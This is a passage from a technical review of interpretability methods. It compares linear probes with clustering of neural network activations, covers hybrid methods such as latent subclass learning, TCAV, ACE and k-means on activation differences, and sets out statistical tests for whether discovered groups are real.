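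Training on labels does not guarantee separate density peaks either. AlexNet, an early image classifier, chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 56.5% of test images. The network's last step is linear, so class information must be linearly readable just before it. But at the output, the ARI between the clusters and the 300 classes was only 0.05.

Doimo's thesis appeared online in October 2025 but dates from 2022, and it covers networks from 2012 to 2020. Its findings about where groups appear may not apply to current language models. In Llama, for instance, Doimo and colleagues found that groups based on exam subject were clearest in the early layers.

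### Later comparisons in language models

Given five example questions, Llama-3-8B resembled AlexNet in that it often answered correctly without forming a dense group of activations for each answer letter. Doimo and colleagues explain that the model chooses the right letter as long as the activation is on the correct side of the boundary, even if only barely, so the region between two answers need not be sparse. They expect clearer density peaks when the model is more confident.

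Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, compared probes with k-means in seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and took the activation at the end of a prompt that asked for the emotion.

The activations in every model divided most clearly into two groups, which separated positive from negative emotions with 78% to 84% accuracy. With 28 groups, agreement with the 28 labels peaked at only 0.17 to 0.21 on a measure that, like the ARI, is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Linear probes on the same layers had an average F1 of 0.36 to 0.40 across the 28 labels, which is well above guessing but far from reliable detection. For four broad classes of sentiment, the F1 was 0.62 to 0.65.

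The groups still reflected the finer distinctions to some extent. Two comments with the same emotion fell into the same group 14% to 18% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for different emotions in the same family and about 3% for emotions from different families. In every model, fear and nervousness were one of the three pairs most often combined.

Iyer and colleagues suggest that the models may either represent fine distinctions weakly or represent them along a continuum that k-means divides badly. The probe results partly support the second explanation. The labels may also contribute, since annotators often disagreed about nervousness. The label counts were also very uneven, with 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 for grief, which makes a separate cluster for grief unlikely.

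Changing the input also had a large effect. In the smallest Llama model, the best agreement with the 28 labels was 0.106 when the model read only the comment and 0.171 when the prompt asked about emotion. Averaging over the comment's tokens reduced the 0.171 to 0.045. Whether a probe and a clustering disagree therefore depends partly on which activations the researcher chose.

### What each method adds

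A probe can detect information that has no density gap around it, as in the divided strip, the overlapping bell curves and most layers of ResNet152. However, its accuracy can stop being informative once it reaches a maximum. In ResNet152, a probe that separates animals from objects scores nearly the same at layer 124 as at the output, but clustering finds two broad groups at layer 124 and hundreds of narrow ones at the output.

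Clustering therefore adds information about scale, meaning how coarsely or finely the inputs separate, through the number and size of the groups and the saddles between them. At the output of VGG19, another image classifier, almost two-thirds of the images were in large groups that mixed several classes. The vision transformer had 605 groups for the same 300 classes, so it often split a class into several pieces. (The number of groups alone does not show learning, because an untrained ResNet152 has dozens of peaks too.)

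The scale also depends on the settings. When Doimo and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B questions without examples, raising Z from 0 to 4 merged most of the peaks and lowered the ARI with the exam subjects from 0.28 to 0.02. With five examples in the prompt, the ARI stayed between 0.72 and 0.82. An analyst who tried only Z = 4 would have missed that the model weakly groups questions by subject even without examples.

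## Methods that use labels and clusters together

A probe finds only concepts that someone has labeled, while clustering tends to group activations by whatever varies most among them. Combining the two can reduce both problems. Researchers have used a broad label to guide a search for narrower groups, trained probes on groups found by clustering, and clustered the differences between activations instead of the activations themselves. Another option is to remove the concepts that probes already detect and cluster what is left.

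### Finding subgroups within a broad label

Latent subclass learning, the hybrid that Michael and colleagues proposed, starts from examples with only a yes-or-no label, such as whether a phrase names an entity. It returns a probe that answers the question and also sorts the positives into subclasses that nobody labelled. An ordinary logistic probe has one direction, but this one has N. Each direction gives the input x a score, s_i = w_i·x, and the probability of a yes is

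P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ e^(s_i)) = Σ e^(s_i) / (1 + Σ e^(s_i)),

where σ is the logistic function. The highest score determines the subclass.

Suppose an input scores 2 for one subclass and −1 for the other. The exponentials of the scores sum to 7.39 + 0.37 = 7.76, so the probability of a yes is 7.76/8.76, or 0.89. An input that scores −1 and 2 has the same probability but belongs to the other subclass. Training on the yes-or-no labels therefore rewards a high score in any subclass.

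With so much freedom, the probe could put every positive in the same subclass. Michael and colleagues add two penalties to discourage this. Let q(x) be the probabilities that x belongs to each subclass, and let H be their entropy, which is 0 if one subclass has all the probability and log N if all N have equal shares. The penalties are

L_spread = log N − H(average of q(x)),

L_sharp = average of H(q(x)).

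The first is lowest when the probe uses all the subclasses equally often, and the second is lowest when each input clearly belongs to one subclass. Both are needed, because the probe can minimize the first alone by splitting every input evenly among the subclasses, and the second alone by putting every input in the same subclass.

Both failures appeared when Michael and colleagues tested the method on BERT-large with 32 subclasses. The positives were named entities, such as people, organisations and dates, and the negatives were other noun phrases. They compared the groups with the official entity types using a version of F1 for clusterings. For each entity, precision is the share of its group that has the same type, and recall is the share of its type that is in the same group.

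| Training | F1 | Yes-or-no accuracy | Effective number of groups | Subclasses each input is split between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full entity labels | 0.87 | 94% | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Yes-or-no labels, no penalties | 0.41 | 96% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| With L_spread only | 0.27 | 96% | 4.8 | 31.2 |
| With L_sharp only | 0.23 | 93% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With both penalties | 0.48 | 88% | 7.0 | 1.1 |

Putting all the entities in one group also scores 0.23, about half the score of the method with both penalties. That method still scored far below the probe with full labels, and the penalties lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no question by 8 points.

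Latent subclass learning's lower score can still be stronger evidence about how the model organises entities. Training a probe on labels for people rewards any direction that separates people from other entities, even a faint one. Latent subclass learning doesn't specifically reward that separation, because splitting entities by type answers the yes-or-no question no better than many other splits. If one subclass matches people anyway, the distinction is probably prominent in the activations.

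The subclasses differed between models. ELMo had a clear group for people, with an F1 of 0.81 compared with BERT's 0.48. BERT had a clearer group for dates, with an F1 of 0.70 compared with ELMo's 0.38. Both models separated small numbers, up to about seven, from larger ones, and grouped the small ones with ordinals such as "third". The official labels separate ordinals from other numbers and ignore size, so a probe trained on them would not have revealed this grouping. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the groups, because the overall F1 was only 0.26 with BERT's context-free word vectors, compared with 0.50 for each full model in the main runs.

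A low F1 is harder to interpret. For semantic roles, such as who does an action and who undergoes it, both models scored 0.24, slightly below the word vectors. But they divided the roles into about 20 effective groups, compared with about 9 in the official scheme. Some official labels mean different things with different verbs, so part of this extra division may be reasonable.

The method can also miss real distinctions. Neither model's groups matched events, laws or languages, which Michael and colleagues attribute to the world knowledge needed to recognise them. L_spread may also contribute, because it favours groups of equal size and so discourages a small group for a rare type. Michael and colleagues describe the test as having high specificity but low power, so a match is much stronger evidence than the lack of one.

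The detailed labels also had some influence on the result, because Michael and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties partly by comparing BERT-large's groups with the official types. They did not tune the penalties on ELMo, so ELMo's group for people is cleaner evidence. The probe combines several layers and has its own hidden layer, so its subclasses may not be groups in any single layer's activations.

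Labels for some classes can also help find others. Uddin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space*, start with labelled images of known classes and unlabelled images of new ones. They train an encoder on the known classes, then convert its activations into scores for visual attributes such as "striped" or "metallic", using CLIP to measure how well each attribute fits each image. A classifier sorts the unlabelled images into new classes using only these scores, so each new class comes with a list of its most and least active attributes.

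Overall accuracy was 92.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 76.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. UNO, an earlier method that does not use named attributes, scored 93.4% and 73.2% respectively. These figures include the known classes, so they do not measure discovery alone. The method also needs the number of new classes in advance. Because it trains the encoder for the task, it can't show how an existing model groups its inputs.

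### Turning a group into labels for a probe

The reverse approach begins with clustering and then uses cluster membership as the label for a probe. It developed from work on image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, along with random photographs, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which is the same as a linear probe's direction.

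TCAV then tests whether a small step along this direction would raise the network's score for a class. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 40 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. This score comes closer than a probe's accuracy to measuring whether the network uses a concept. But a random direction would also raise the zebra score for some photographs, so researchers need to compare the TCAV score with the scores of random directions.

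An analyst using TCAV still has to think of the concept and collect the examples. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) automates both tasks with a method called ACE. It cuts images of one class into segments, clusters the segments by their activations in an image network, and removes outliers. TCAV then uses each remaining group as a set of concept examples and ranks the groups by their importance for the class.

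Removing outliers serves much the same purpose as HDBSCAN's noise label. Ghorbani and colleagues reason that a segment unlike the rest of its group is either meaningless or an example of a concept too rare to form a group. In the second case, ACE loses the concept. Ghorbani and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on the segmentation, the clustering and, above all, whether distances in the network match what people see as similar.

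The number of segments and groups can also affect which concepts are found. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes an interactive tool that by default takes 50 images per class, cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and uses k-means to divide all the segments into ten groups. Each group then holds about 725 of the 7,250 segments on average, so a detail that appears in only a few images is unlikely to get its own group. *FastCAV* (2025) later reported that a faster way to compute the concept vectors gave similar explanations in both TCAV and ACE.

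In the appendices to their work on SuperActivators, Goldberg and colleagues directly compared probes trained on human labels with probes trained on clusters. They used k-means to divide token activations into 1,000 groups and trained a linear probe to recognise each group. For each labelled concept, they picked the group whose probe detected it best on validation data. They did the same with the groups' centroids. The F1 scores below are for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using the highest-scoring token in each text or image.

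| Dataset | Average of labelled examples | Probe trained on labels | Centroid of a group | Probe trained on a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (images) | 0.754 | 0.827 | 0.730 | 0.729 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.533 | 0.567 | 0.540 | 0.537 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.591 | 0.639 | 0.605 | 0.608 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.525 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.679 |
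| GoEmotions (text) | 0.330 | 0.449 | 0.387 | 0.452 |

Goldberg and colleagues also tested CLIP on the images and Qwen3-Embedding-4B on the text, for 12 combinations of model and dataset in all. The probe trained on labels did best in 11 of them, beating the probe trained on a group by 0.04 on average. Several of the differences on text are within the margin of error, but the difference on COCO is well outside it.

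A group's centroid scored higher than a probe trained on that group in eight of the 12 combinations. The clearest exception was GoEmotions with Llama. The centroid usually did better possibly because the probe learns what distinguishes its group from the other 999 groups, which may not be what distinguishes the labelled concept from everything else.

The group scores are a best case because labels selected the group, as they selected a region in Rumbelow's test of Exemplar Partitioning.

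A probe trained to predict clusters can also assign new inputs to them, which is useful because Dalvi and colleagues had found that choosing the nearest centroid worked poorly. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) clusters word activations and trains a logistic regression to predict each word's cluster. The aim is to explain a model's prediction by showing the cluster of the word that most influenced it.

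On held-out activations from BERT's last layer, the classifier picked the right one of 600 groups 84% of the time when BERT had been fine-tuned to label parts of speech. For sentiment, with 400 groups, it was right 68% of the time for BERT and 66% for Llama-2-7B-chat. The right group was among its top five guesses at least 94% of the time in all three cases, so most mistakes were probably between neighbouring groups. (High accuracy says little about whether the groups are real, since the labels came from the same activations.)

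In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) use discovered concepts as a probe's inputs instead of its labels. They train an SAE on CLIP's activations for one large image collection and name each feature after the English word whose CLIP vector is closest to it. They then keep the features fixed and train sparse linear classifiers on them for other datasets. The discovery step doesn't use class labels, so the same features can serve several tasks. Each prediction is a weighted sum of named features, so the quality of an explanation depends on how well the names fit. In a user study, features that were less similar to their assigned word also tended to have less consistent images.

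### Clustering differences between activations

In the earlier cube example, clustering split the French texts into four groups by whether they were questions and whether they were formal. Subtracting a formal question in another language, at (−1, 1, 1), from a formal question in French, at (1, 1, 1), gives (2, 0, 0). The same subtraction with informal statements also gives (2, 0, 0). Clustering the differences can therefore find the direction for French.

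Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, turn this idea into a general method. (The title refers to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who treated concepts as differences.) They pair the activations at random, so that each is subtracted from another once and has another subtracted from it once, and run k-means on the differences. Each centroid becomes a candidate direction. The method needs only unlabelled activations and the number of directions to find, and it produces something like a set of probes whose concepts have yet to be identified.

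Their justification comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to separate two labelled classes. If the classes have means μ_A and μ_B and covariances Σ_A and Σ_B, the direction that separates them best is

c ∝ (Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B).

If each class spreads equally in all directions, the covariances only change the length of c, so c ∝ μ_A − μ_B. Cornet and colleagues then treat two single activations, x_i and x_j, as the centres of two small clusters, which gives c ∝ x_i − x_j. When the assumption of equal spread fails, as it does when points spread along a diagonal, the difference of means can be a poor probe. They also derived a version that allows for unequal spread, but it gave no better results.

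Real differences are also messier than those in the cube. If a layer represented ten independent concepts, each present in half the texts, only about 1% of random pairs would differ in exactly one concept, and a typical pair would differ in five. K-means has to group differences that share a concept before averaging can cancel the other concepts.

Cornet and colleagues found that some differences dominated the clustering. These were directions along which most inputs score close to zero and a few score very high, and they produced many near-duplicate groups. To reduce their influence, the method weights each difference d by the inverse of its skewness, which measures how lopsided the scores d·x are:

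skewness = average of (score − mean)³ / σ³,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the skewness is negative, the method reverses the direction. The weighting may work against rare concepts. A score that is 1 for 10% of inputs and 0 for the rest has a skewness of about 2.7, and if it is 1 for only 1% of inputs, the skewness is about 9.8.

Cornet and colleagues evaluated the methods on 20 labelled tasks, using image, text and audio models. For each label, they fitted a separate logistic probe to each direction's scores and kept the lowest loss (the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer). K-means on differences had the lowest loss of the unsupervised methods on 13 of the 20 tasks. Its average rank was 1.65, ahead of 2.65 for the best type of SAE. The table compares K-means on differences with the best SAE on each task and with discriminant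 analysis trained on the labels.

| Model and task | Discriminant analysis, with labels | K-means on differences | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 100 ImageNet classes | 0.0044 | 0.0055 | 0.0096 |
| CLIP, genres of painting | 0.0976 | 0.1230 | 0.1360 |
| DeBERTa, named entities | 0.0429 | 0.0665 | 0.0775 |
| DeBERTa, sentiment of film reviews | 0.6394 | 0.6849 | 0.6836 |
| BART, named entities | 0.6326 | 0.2148 | 0.2719 |

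The losses can be compared only within a row. Always predicting a 1% probability would give a loss of about 0.056 for an ImageNet class, so 0.0055 is a large improvement. For sentiment, always predicting 50% gives 0.693, so neither unsupervised method found a very useful single direction in DeBERTa. In the last row, discriminant analysis did worse despite having the labels, which Cornet and colleagues attribute to BART's activations not meeting the method's assumptions. Discriminant analysis is therefore not a reliable upper limit for the other methods.

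Using differences accounts for only part of the gain. For named entities in DeBERTa, k-means had a loss of 0.118 on ordinary activations and 0.084 on differences, which is about the same as a standard SAE. Adding the skewness weighting lowered the loss further, to 0.067. The weighting also made the 6,144 directions more varied, raising their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions they span, from about 6 to 182. The comparison does not include weighted k-means on ordinary activations, so it is unclear how much the weighting would help there.

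The number of directions is large for the amount of data. AudioSet's training set had about 18,000 clips, so with one difference per clip, each group averages only about three differences. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not any contrast recurs. A density-based method might fit better because it could leave out differences that resemble no others, but density is hard to measure in 768 dimensions.

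The directions can affect what a model does. When Cornet and colleagues added a direction they had identified as baseball to DeBERTa's activations, a sentence about the New York Knicks beating the Los Angeles Lakers became one about the Yankees beating the Dodgers. They chose this example, so it does not show how many of the 6,144 directions would have a recognisable effect.

### Removing known concepts before clustering

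When Farquhar and colleagues added a random word to each prompt, k-means no longer separated film reviews by sentiment. A probe could easily detect the added word, so one option is to remove the word's direction from the activations and cluster again. This combination of probing and clustering is a proposal, and the examples below are calculations on invented points.

If w is the probe's direction, the projection

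h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

removes the part of h that lies along w. In the earlier example where a word separates texts by 10 and sentiment by 4, the four groups are at (5, 2), (5, −2), (−5, 2) and (−5, −2). Removing (1, 0) leaves only (0, 2) and (0, −2), and k-means with two groups now splits the texts by sentiment.

Removing several directions one after another can fail when they are not perpendicular. Removing (1, 0, 0) from (3, 1, 2) leaves (0, 1, 2), but then removing (1, 1, 0) gives (−0.5, 0.5, 2), which again has a component along the first direction. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions, then h′ = h − UUᵀh removes them all at once. In this example, it gives (0, 0, 2).

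Even with one concept, removal can be incomplete because an accurate probe may point in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, the difference-of-means probe was about 98% accurate, but random variation in the irrelevant dimensions tilted its direction by about 46 degrees. Removing that direction would leave the class means more than 4 apart, down from 6. More labelled examples would help. So would repeatedly fitting a new probe and removing its direction until a new probe does no better than chance on new data, but each round also deletes any other information along the removed direction.

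Linear removal also fails for a concept that no linear probe detects. In the core-and-ring arrangement, for example, there is no direction to remove, so a density-based method will find the known concept again.

The opposite risk is removing too much. Suppose that 90% of the texts with one added word are positive and 90% of the texts with the other are negative. The difference of means for the word is now (10, 3.2), which includes some sentiment. Removing it leaves the two most common kinds of text, which have opposite sentiments, only 0.76 apart instead of at least 4. Lightly penalised logistic regression would do better here because it would find a direction close to (1, 0), but it cannot always separate concepts that occur together.

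An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives an idea of how much one subtraction can remove, although its purpose was to test whether a model used a group, not to prepare activations for clustering. They subtracted the centroid of the group most relevant to the prediction from the last-layer activation that a fine-tuned RoBERTa uses to classify a text. This changed 44% of the answers about sentiment and 46% of those about toxicity, but only 9% of those about whether one sentence follows from another. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed fewer than 1%.

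Subtracting a centroid removes everything the group's members have in common, not just the property the group is named for. In the sentiment model, 95% of the last-layer groups consisted almost entirely of positive or of negative texts, so their centroids probably contained much of the information the model used to classify sentiment. Accuracy fell from 96% to 56%, which could happen if the model had lost most of that information and was defaulting to one answer. The centroids of other groups would be a better comparison than random vectors, because in 768 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the few directions that affect the answer.

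Anyone who removes a concept before clustering could check the result in a similar way. A new probe for the removed concept should have an AUROC close to 0.5 on held-out data, while probes for other known concepts should score about as well as before. The new groups should also differ from those that appear after removing the same number of random directions, since any change to the space can change the clustering.

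If every input is labeled, a simpler way to hold a known concept constant is to cluster the inputs that have it separately from those that don't. In the example, clustering the texts separately by added word reveals the sentiment groups without changing any activations. This method also works when the known concept is not linear. But as the number of known concepts grows, the groups quickly become too small to cluster.

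## Testing whether a group is real and whether its name fits

Many clustering algorithms return groups even when the activations contain none, and some natural checks don't detect the mistake. Suppose we draw 200 numbers from one bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then split them at the median. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. A t-test divides this difference of 1.6 by its standard error, about 0.085, so the t statistic is about 19. With a random split, the t statistic would fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. It is so large here because we put the large numbers in one half and the small numbers in the other, so it isn't evidence of two populations.

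Biologists have the same problem when they sort cells into types by gene activity and then look for genes that differ between the types. In *ClusterDE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2023) call this "double dipping" because biologists use the same data to create the groups and to test them.

Training a probe to recover the groups is just as circular. In the bell-curve example, a probe could tell the halves apart perfectly, and it would do almost as well on new draws sorted by the same rule. For k-means, some linear classifier always reproduces the groups exactly. The squared distance from a point x to the centroid μ_j is

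‖x − μ_j‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μ_j·x + ‖μ_j‖².

K-means assigns a point x to the centroid μ_j with the smallest squared distance, ‖x‖² − 2μ_j·x + ‖μ_j‖². The first term is the same for every centroid, so the nearest centroid is the one with the highest value of μ_j·x − ‖μ_j‖²/2, which is a linear score. Because a linear classifier can therefore reproduce any k-means grouping, the logistic regression that Sharma and colleagues trained to place new code tokens in k-means groups does not test whether those groups are real.

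Holding out data doesn't help if the clustering rule also sorts the held-out points. If we find the middle of 100 draws and use it to divide the other 100, the t statistic is still about 13. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated a similar case in two dimensions. They drew points from a single bell curve, clustered some of them, and assigned each of the rest to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours. An ordinary test on the held-out points still found differences between clusters far too often.

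### Tests that allow for the clustering step

Gao and colleagues' solution is to change what the test compares the result with. Their p-value is, in essence,

p = P(distance between group means ≥ observed distance | the algorithm returns these two groups),

calculated on the assumption that the groups have the same true mean. To find it, they slide the two groups together and apart along the line between their means and work out at which distances the algorithm would still return them. They then compare the observed distance only with those.

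In the bell-curve example, the gap between the highest number in the lower half and the lowest in the upper half is typically only about 0.0125. If we slid the halves together by more than that, they would overlap, and splitting at the middle would give different halves. The observed distance of 1.6 is therefore close to the smallest that would give the same halves. With a gap of 0.0125, the p-value is about 0.37, so the test correctly finds nothing unusual.

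The method assumes normally distributed data with uncorrelated components and the same known variance in every direction. Activations are unlikely to meet these conditions. The method also imposes extra conditions to make the calculation tractable, which can make real differences harder to detect. Gao and colleagues work out the calculation for hierarchical clustering, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) covers tests of one component at a time after hierarchical or k-means clustering. Neither provides an exact test for HDBSCAN.

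A significant difference in means would also not establish that there is a gap between two groups. In the divided strip, inputs fill a long strip evenly, so there is no gap between the two halves. Their means still differ, and a test could correctly reject the hypothesis that the means are equal.

Another approach is to cluster one part of the data and test the groups on a separate part. Biologists can do this by dividing each gene count at random into two smaller counts, which gives two versions of every cell. Song and colleagues found that the resulting p-values are too small when genes are correlated. Some cells then have higher values across a whole set of genes, so if clustering separates them from the other cells in one version, the same difference appears in the other version, even if all the cells are of one type. Clustering on half of an activation's components and testing the groups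 on the other half would have the same weakness.

### Simulated data with only one group

Song and colleagues' method, ClusterDE, repeats the same clustering and testing on simulated data. The simulated data has the same number of cells, the same average and variance for each gene, and similar correlations between genes, but only one cell type. ClusterDE then subtracts each gene's simulated score from its real one. On five collections of cells that each contained a single type, existing methods reported thousands of differing genes, while ClusterDE reported none in 22 of 25 analyses (five tests per collection).

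For activations, the simplest version is to draw the same number of points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. In the earlier example of two classes with means 6 apart, the simulated data forms one bell curve along the line between the means, with a similar range but no dip in the middle. The analyst then runs the full procedure on the simulated data, including UMAP and any search for the best settings, and compares the number of groups, the noise rate and the DBCV score with those from the real data.

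This comparison can fail in both directions. Real activations may be skewed or lie on a curved surface, and so differ from a normal distribution without forming groups. If they lie on a two-dimensional sheet crumpled through 50 dimensions, the simulated points will fill all 50, and density methods will find less structure in them. The real data could then produce more groups just because its intrinsic dimension is lower.

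Shuffling each component separately across inputs is easier, but it destroys the correlations between components. Real activations may then appear more structured than the shuffled ones only because of those correlations.

An even weaker comparison shuffles only the group labels. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) compares k-means groups of mathematical solutions with 200 random divisions into groups of the same sizes. It uses the silhouette score, which is high when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. But k-means is designed to make groups compact, so it would easily score higher than a random division even on data from a single bell curve. A test for separate groups should compare the result with k-means run on simulated data that has no separate groups.

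### Untrained networks and shuffled inputs

A group can be real even if the model didn't learn it. Inputs have structure of their own, and a network with random weights may preserve much of it. Running the same inputs through an untrained copy of the network shows how much structure survives without training.

Doimo found about 50 to 100 density peaks in the layers of an untrained ResNet152. Its early blocks had more peaks than those of the trained network. Over 85% of the images were in peaks with more than 1,000 members. Doimo attributes the number of peaks partly to the low intrinsic dimension, which was below 40 in every layer. The number also depends on how density is estimated. At the input, using 30 neighbours for every point gave four peaks, while choosing the number of neighbours separately for each point gave 49.

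The contents of the peaks are more informative than their number. During training, the number of peaks at the output rose from 57 to 394, and their ARI with the 300 image classes grew steadily to 0.45.

Language models have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature, and they scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. For the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores were near chance when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so the test could detect a lack of structure.

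What did differ was how many words each feature responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, while in the random ones most features still responded to one or a few tokens. The same measure works for clusters if p_t is the share of members that are token t. A group made up only of the word "in" has an entropy of 0, while one divided equally among 16 words has an entropy of 4 bits. Low-entropy groups are the ones most likely to appear in a random network too, because every occurrence of a word starts from the same vector.

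*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some points in its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. Clustering carries the same risk, since testing 1,000 meaningless groups at the 5% level would produce about 50 apparent discoveries.

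Correcting for the number of tests solves that problem, but not the problem of structure that survives in a random network. For that, the test repeats the analysis on B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the groups in a trained network have an ARI of 0.3 with a set of labels, and four of 100 random networks reach that score, p is (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.05. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares 13 candidate groups of SAE features with three null groups. This is a useful check, but with only three null groups, the same formula can't give a p-value below 0.25.

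The paper applied the test to probes on BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. BERT may still represent sentiment. The probes used the average activation of each text, which depends on the text's words even in a random network, and words such as "awful" reveal a lot about sentiment. Part-of-speech probes did better on BERT than on the random networks only in the middle layers.

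*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other null models, including partly trained networks and networks with only some blocks randomised. It also lists random rotations of the activations, but these are no use for testing clusters because a rotation leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged, so HDBSCAN would return the same groups.

Shuffling the words in each text tests whether groups depend on word order. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) shuffles the words but keeps a full stop at the end, so the last token is always the same. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) averages over 20 random orders of each prompt. If a group remains after shuffling, word order isn't needed to produce it, though the model may still have learned which words belong together.

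| Comparison | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Components shuffled separately | The spread of each component | Correlations and groups |
| Normal distribution with the same mean and covariance | Spread and correlations | Gaps, curves and skew |
| Untrained network | Inputs and architecture | Everything learned |
| Shuffled words | Vocabulary and trained weights | Word order |

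### Stability

A real group should reappear when we repeat the analysis. *Clustering Stability* (2010) describes a popular way to apply this idea, which is to choose the number of clusters that gives the most repeatable result.

A division can be repeatable even when there are no groups. Suppose we run k-means with two centres on each of two samples of 200 draws from the same bell curve. Each run divides the curve near the middle, so the two resulting divisions classify about 95% of new points in the same way, which gives an average ARI of about 0.8. With 20,000 draws in each sample, the ARI is about 0.98. K-means with two centres also tends to split any long cloud of points across its length in the same way. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with three real clusters, two of them close together. K-means with two centres always merges the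 close pair, so its result is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong.

Each repetition also has to change something that could affect the result. Varying the random seed makes sense for k-means, but HDBSCAN has no random start and returns the same groups whenever it runs on the same data. To test HDBSCAN's groups, an analyst can change the sample, for example by clustering two halves of the inputs separately and using each result to classify a third set of inputs.

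Noise points can make agreement between HDBSCAN runs look much better than it is. Suppose two runs label the same 800 of 1,000 points as noise but sort the other 200 into four equal groups at random. The ARI is about 0.97 if noise is treated as a fifth group, but about 0 if only the 200 grouped points are counted. Researchers should report agreement among assigned points separately from agreement about which points are noise.

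A positive ARI is also easy to get. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) compares groupings of GPT-2's vocabulary from different runs of k-means. Agreement fell as the number of groups rose, but it was always far above zero. A single score for all the groups can also hide differences between them. For one group, a more informative measure is the number of members that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. If a group has 50 members in one run and 60 in the next, with 45 in common, the result is 45/65, or 0.69.

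Changing the clustering method is a harder test of whether a group is real. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a claim that the metaphors language models write about time fall into two main clusters. On the original 2,150 responses from 43 models, HDBSCAN found five groups, another method suggested four, and a third gave more than two, so none of them supported the claim.

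Agreement between neighbouring layers is weaker evidence, since a group can persist simply because the activations changed little from one layer to the next.

### When a stable group comes from the dataset

A group can pass all these tests and still exist only because of how somebody chose the inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) used 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. In a UMAP plot of BERT's activations, the sentences clustered neatly by source, and a linear classifier could tell the sources apart. Changing the seed or taking a random half of the sentences would not remove these clusters, but adding other kinds of text might fill the gaps between them.

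BERT represents differences between these sources, so the clusters are not purely an artefact. But they don't show that BERT divides English in general into those kinds of text.

Testing on a new collection of text helps show whether a feature comes from the model or from the dataset. In their test of atomic features, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections. Any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For directions found by PCA, the overlap was at most 15% and usually zero. Features that recur across collections are better candidates for further testing, although a feature missing from one collection may just be rare there.

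### Writing a name and testing it

A list of a group's members doesn't specify the concept they share, so someone has to name it. In the automated method that Peng and colleagues describe, a language model proposes a name for a feature by comparing texts where the feature's value is high with texts where it is low. A language model then decides which texts in a set fit the name, and the name's score is how well those decisions match the feature's actual values.

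Heap and colleagues describe three versions of the second step. In detection, the judge reads whole texts and picks those in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the judge reads texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. In simulation, which takes more compute, the judge predicts how active the feature is on each token.

For a cluster, the judge can instead use the name to predict membership. The test should include non-members and members that were not used to write the name. Random non-members are usually too easy to rule out. If a group of drug dosages is named "medical text", the name will seem to fit because most random texts are not medical. The nearest texts outside the group might be descriptions of symptoms, which the judge would mistake for members because the name is too broad.

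A name that does well on balanced sets of members and non-members can still be too broad. Suppose a group has 500 members among 100,000 texts, and its name fits 95% of the members and only 2% of the other texts. The name then fits 475 members and 1,990 non-members, so fewer than one in five of the texts it fits belong to the group.

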